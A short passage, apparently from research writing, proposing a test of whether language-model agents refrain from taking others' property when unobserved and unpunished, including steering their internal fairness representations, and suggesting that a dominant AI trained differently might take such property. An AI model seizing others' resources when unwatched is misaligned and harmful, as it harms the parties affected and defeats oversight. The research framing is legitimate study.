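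A more demanding test would give a model real no-deal payoffs, confirm that it could correctly state how much it would gain by taking, and remove retaliation, observers and later rounds. Researchers would then increase the gain step by step to see whether a large enough gain ended any restraint. They could also adjust the model's internal processing. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares agents adjusted this way in the ultimatum game with neutral agents and agents told to value fairness. If weakening a model's internal representation of fairness made it start taking, while it still correctly stated what it could gain, a learned norm would be the best explanation of its earlier restraint.

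Even then, the result would mainly be evidence about training. Developers reward models for being considerate and honest, so a model may leave other parties' property alone even when it would gain by taking it. A dominant AI trained differently could understand the same situation and have no reason to leave that property alone.
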